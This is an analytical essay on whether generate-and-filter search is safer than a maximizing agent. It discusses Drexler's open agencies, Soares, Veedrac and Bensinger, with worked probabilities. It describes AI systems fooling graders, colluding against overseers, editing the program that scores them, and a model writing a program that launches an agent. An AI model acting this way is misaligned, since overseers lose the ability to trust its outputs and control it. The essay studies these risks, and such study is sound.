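Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that competition need not force firms to maximize. A firm that can't foresee the results of its choices can't pick the one that will bring the most profit. But the market still removes firms that lose money and keeps those that make a profit, whatever their reasons for acting. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago by randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knew where the petrol was could predict which travellers would get far without assuming that any of them had planned their route.

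In Alchian's account, the market is a generate-and-filter search in which firms are the candidates and profit is the test. Competition can therefore produce successful firms even if no firm maximizes, which weakens the inference from convex payoffs to maximizing agents. The inference could still hold, because the same filter would favour maximizers if they regularly earned more than other firms.

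The market also selects on a proxy, past profit, which may not reflect risks that haven't yet caused a loss. Suppose 1,000 firms adopt a practice that raises profits but carries a 5 percent chance of ruin each year. After ten years, about 600 survive, and they have earned more than competitors that avoided it. If new firms copy the most profitable survivors, the practice will spread even though none of them set out to take the risk.

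## Whether the whole system is a maximizer

Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring candidate from a finished list and then stops. It doesn't choose actions over time, so it isn't a maximizing agent. That distinction is less reassuring when the candidates are plans, because a plan is a list of actions over time. A company that carries out the highest-scoring of a million plans may do exactly what a maximizing agent would do. Researchers therefore disagree about whether combining a generator with a filter is any safer than using a maximizing agent.

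### Drexler's open agencies

The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed a way to do very demanding work without a single agent in charge. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that studies of highly capable AI usually cast it as the mind of a rational agent, a model that theorists first developed as an idealized picture of human decision-makers. In *The Open Agency Model*, he divides a large task into four jobs:

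1. People give a goal to several generative models as a prompt, and the models propose a variety of plans.
2. Independent critics compare the plans and help to select one. Most of the models' outputs go no further.
3. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with its own task, schedule and budget.
4. Other independent systems monitor progress, and people revise the plan in response.

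Drexler contrasts this with a "unitary agent", which keeps its goals and plans inside itself and acts on them. Such an agent may defend its goal against anyone who tries to change it. A generative model receives its goal in a prompt, so people can change the goal by writing another prompt. Its plans also have to be readable by other components, and critics can reject a badly explained plan. Drexler accepts that single agents suit quick, narrow tasks such as driving. He intends his model for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, which need many skills over a long time.

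The first two jobs make up an ordinary generate-and-filter search. With all four jobs, the agency as a whole acts over many steps, responds to feedback and favours high-scoring plans, so it has every property of the worrying kind of agent except an unbounded goal. Drexler writes in the later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that the approach can reach superintelligent levels of ability although "neither the parts nor the whole" amount to a superintelligent AI. Whether the whole stays bounded depends on the people who set its tasks. A company that always wants more profit could give an open agency one bounded task after another for as long as the company exists.

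A commenter on Drexler's essay doubts that having many parts makes a system's goals easier to change. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, yet their goals are very hard for outsiders to change. The commenter adds that developers could give a single agent a deadline and a budget too. These points seem right. An open agency is easy to redirect only if none of its parts can block a new prompt, and its designers have to arrange that separately.

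Another commenter estimates that running many models to check one another would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware, and expects companies to pay for it where a misbehaving AI could bankrupt them. Where mistakes cost less, companies might choose a single agent because it is cheaper.

A different comment raises doubt about how much the selection step contributes. Reviewers could hardly read more than about four billion plans, and picking one out of four billion conveys 32 bits, as much as 32 yes-or-no answers, because 2^32 is about 4.3 billion. A detailed plan contains kilobytes of information. If it contains four kilobytes, or about 32,000 bits, the reviewers' choice accounts for about a thousandth of it and the generator supplies the rest.

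The commenter would rather show reviewers two plans at a time and use each verdict to improve the next pair. Reviewing four billion plans this way would yield two billion bits of information, enough to shape a plan in detail. But this is cumulative selection, and each round loosens the limit on how far selection can favour a dangerous plan. Getting more control over the plan's contents would therefore mean giving up some of the protection of a single batch.

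### A dangerous component

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that dividing the work only moves the problem. His *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022) predates the open agency essay and responds to Drexler's earlier proposal for separate AI services, each with a limited job. Soares warns that the Drexler he answers is imaginary and may misrepresent the real one.

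Soares argues that splitting a system into services leaves designers with one of two problems. Either none of the services has what makes intelligence powerful, and the system is too weak to matter, or at least one is generally intelligent, and the designers face the whole problem of making that service safe. He expects this to be hard because he thinks an AI's abilities will at some point spread quickly to many new areas, while the good behaviour it learned in training will not. Its past behaviour would then be poor evidence of what it will do next.

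The first half of the dilemma is weak in many fields with convex payoffs. Soares asks whether a divided system could protect the world from other people's AI, and he expects an undivided system to cause a catastrophe before it could do so. A drug company needs much less than that, and even a docking program with one narrow job can help provide it.

On the second half, Drexler replies that dividing the work among models does not require making each one less capable, and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. He therefore accepts that a component may be dangerously capable. For protection, he relies on separating the roles, so that the model that writes a plan neither chooses it nor carries it out. Drexler thinks designers can prevent such components from colluding against people, while critics expect systems much smarter than their designers to cooperate whenever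 they would all gain from it.

This reply is most convincing where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Some scheduling programs, for example, search for the shortest timetable and prove that no shorter one exists. A very capable model can suggest where such a program should search first. A bad suggestion slows the program down, but it can't make the answer wrong.

No similar proof exists for a plan to build a factory. A model that can design the factory, deal with suppliers and satisfy regulators can probably also write a plan whose faults the critics would miss. Soares's objection still largely applies to such plans, because the critics are filters with errors of their own.

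### A plan that builds an agent

Veedrac looks for the danger in a component's output instead of in the component itself. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes an imaginary, very capable language model that has no goals, keeps no memory between answers, and can think ahead only as far as a person could in about ten seconds. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model outputs a short program that would query the model for a list of ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the code.

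That program is a simple agent. The model could produce it just by giving a good answer, without having the goal of creating an agent, because trying many ideas automatically is a good way to get paperclips. In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. If someone did run it, it might crash or place a lot of unwanted orders. But with a capable enough model, some of the generated programs might improve on the original, store their results in a shared database, and shut down less efficient copies. The resulting system would pursue paperclips over many steps, although nobody had trained the model to build it.

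Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, because this makes dangerous options available. Agents are simply among the most effective of those options. Rules against particular answers don't help much, since a model forbidden to call itself could recommend calling another model.

Adding a filter makes the search more likely to return a plan that launches an agent. Most plans for getting paperclips involve a shop, but suppose one in 10,000 launches an agent. If the filter ranks plans by how many paperclips they should deliver, and the agent-launching plans rank highest, then sampling 1,000 plans and keeping the best returns one of them about 10 percent of the time.

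One commenter on the essay says the idea that agency and optimization power are independent is clearly false on any reasonable definitions of the two, but doesn't give those definitions. A simple search can have some optimization power without being an agent, as when docking programs ranked 1.7 billion molecules. A dog pursues goals but has little power to optimize anything.

At higher levels of performance, the two are harder to separate. A search that adapts to its results can need far fewer attempts than one that doesn't, so the commenter is probably right about strong optimization in open-ended tasks, where a system that couldn't decide what to try next would rarely find the best plans. This makes Veedrac's imaginary model less plausible, since the model combines extraordinary ability with almost no planning. But the danger in the output remains. Programmers already use language models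 to write programs that call language models, so proposing a simple agent doesn't take extraordinary ability.

### Ambitious ends and the proposal distribution

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argues more generally that most plans that would achieve a very ambitious end are dangerous, whoever or whatever produced them. In his thought experiment, someone draws a plan at random from all those that could be written down and would achieve some technological feat far beyond present human ability. Bensinger expects that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because success would require capabilities that could do much more than the task, and few of the possible plans would use them with any care for people.

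This conclusion depends partly on the proposal distribution. Among the plans that succeed, the ratio of dangerous plans to safe ones is

(dangerous proposals ÷ safe proposals) × (success rate of dangerous plans ÷ success rate of safe plans).

The first factor may be large if the generator draws from everything anyone could write, but a model that imitates human writing makes it small, because people seldom write plans that would kill everyone. The table compares two such models, one that proposes a dangerous plan once in a million draws and one that does so once in a billion. It assumes that one in ten dangerous plans succeeds, whatever the goal.

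| End | Safe plans that succeed | Dangerous share of successes (1 in a million proposed) | Dangerous share of successes (1 in a billion proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1 in 10 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| Hard | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
| Very ambitious | 1 in a billion | 99% | 9% |

When the goal is modest, safe and dangerous plans succeed equally often, so the generator alone determines the risk. As the goal becomes more ambitious, safe plans succeed less often, and a plan's success becomes evidence that it is dangerous. A generator that is a thousand times safer reduces the risk in every row, but in the last row a successful plan still has a 9 percent chance of being dangerous.

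The safety bound for a trusted generator doesn't help with very ambitious goals. A user of the first generator would need about ten million draws to find one success, and those draws would include about ten dangerous plans.

These numbers are invented, and the most important is how much more often dangerous plans succeed than other plans. A large difference is plausible for a goal such as stopping every other AI developer, because a successful plan has to overcome people who resist. It is less plausible for curing a disease or proving a theorem, which can be extremely ambitious goals even though the solution may be a single molecule or a few pages of mathematics. Bensinger's claim is therefore strongest for goals that require control over many people and resources, and weaker for the kinds of goals where search has worked best so far.

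How developers train the generator also matters. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, is safer than reinforcement learning. The formula suggests one reason to agree. Reinforcement learning moves the proposal distribution towards whatever earns reward, so a dangerous method that works may become common even if it was very rare in human writing.

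### Looking for a high grade

Some alignment researchers distinguish between searching for the plan that a grader will rate most highly and choosing the best of a few plans. In the search, a high grade is the goal, so a grading mistake that raises the grade is as good as a real improvement. Someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the most promising also uses grades, but isn't searching for whatever would produce the highest one.

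For example, suppose a mother wants her son to work hard at school and can choose what he cares about. If he cares only about her opinion of his work, he has a reason to deceive her. If he cares about the work itself, he may still compare a few ways to spend the evening, but he gains nothing by deceiving her.

Suppose one ordinary plan in a million fools the grader completely. Someone who considers three plans has about three chances in a million of encountering such a plan, while a search through ten million almost certainly includes one and ranks it first. A generator that has learned to earn high grades might produce one every time.

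Critics reply that choosing among a few plans is not safe in itself, because safety also depends on how those plans were generated. The process that produced them has already excluded nearly all possible plans, and it may have favoured the wrong ones. If half of a generator's plans would fool the grader, a list of three contains at least one such plan 88 percent of the time.

The critics also point out that trying to give a system the right values can fail. The son might come to value difficulty instead of learning and take harder and harder courses while his marks fall. A developer who wants an AI to make diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of them.

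The critics are right about short lists, but the distinction is still useful for asking whether the generator's proposals respond to the filter. The molecules in a fixed library don't change to suit a docking program, so artefacts reach the top only by chance. Grant applicants, however, write for the committee that will judge them, and even a committee that reads only three proposals has to allow for that. A language model trained against a reward model is in the same position as the applicants, even if it later gives only one answer.

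Competition could still favour systems that search for the highest grade. One researcher worries that an AI that doesn't maximize would lose to an equally well-resourced one that does. Defenders of the distinction reply that a system searching for the highest grade must waste effort protecting its grader from its own search. This reply is reasonable for a system that wants good results by its own standards, but less so for a firm whose customers buy based on the proxy score, because the firm gets paid for fooling the grader.

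### Three kinds of candidate

These objections don't apply equally to everything a search can produce. Molecules and proofs are inert until someone uses them. Programs and business plans act once someone deploys them. In some searches, the generators are agents that can affect the filter while the search is running.

| Objection | Inert candidates | Candidates that act once deployed | Agents that can affect the filter |
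|---|---|---|---|
| One component is dangerously capable | If the generator has broad abilities | If the generator has broad abilities | Yes |
| The winner may build an agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most plans for very ambitious ends are dangerous | Rarely | Depends on the end and the generator | Depends on the end and the generator |
| The generator may aim at the grade | If it learned from the filter's scores | If it learned from the filter's scores | Yes, and it may change the filter |

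Hard selection is safest when the candidates are inert. A molecule may be poisonous, but chemists can test it in a closed laboratory, and it won't run a search of its own. The main risk here is overoptimization, which wastes money on bad candidates.

Soares's objection applies to a language model that can prove new theorems, because such a model can probably do many other things, but not to a chemical library, which has no abilities. The model's users have to make sure that they take only a proof from it. This takes some care, because a file containing a formal proof can also contain code that runs while a computer checks the proof.

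With programs and plans, the filter has to predict what a candidate will do later, often in conditions that the tests didn't cover. Veedrac's argument applies directly, but how much it matters depends on what the candidate can do. FunSearch's priority functions only assign numbers to points, so even the best-scoring one can't take actions in the world. A plan for a whole company can include hiring people, borrowing money and running other AI systems. A user can therefore apply much stronger selection to narrow programs than to broad plans.

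Drexler's small steps and independent monitors let people stop a plan that starts badly. They offer less protection if every early step looks harmless, or if the damage comes too quickly for anyone to respond. Bensinger's argument gives users a further reason to ask for narrower goals. A plan to cure one disease with one drug leaves less room for dangerous methods than a plan to end disease.

Agents that can affect the filter are the hardest case. Ordinary candidates can exploit only the faults the filter already has, which repeated selection can find even if no candidate intends to exploit them. An agent can also introduce new faults, for example by editing the program that scores it. Even careful earlier measurements of the filter's errors would then be out of date.

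An agent that alters the filter may cause it to choose a bad candidate from a different agent. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent one in 1,000 chance of altering the filter, at least one does so in 63 percent of searches. The n-fold limit assumes that candidates don't affect one another's scores in this way.

Soares's objection is strongest here, because the generator has both the ability and the access to cause harm. Drexler's division of roles answers the objection only if the agents can't reach the filter, its data or the people who run it. Adamczewski and Bloom took a step toward this by putting their proof checker in a separate container. If the isolation works and only finished proofs come out, users can treat the candidates as inert, however adaptive the agents were in finding them. An agent that runs a company can't work in isolation, because its job is to act on the outside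 world.
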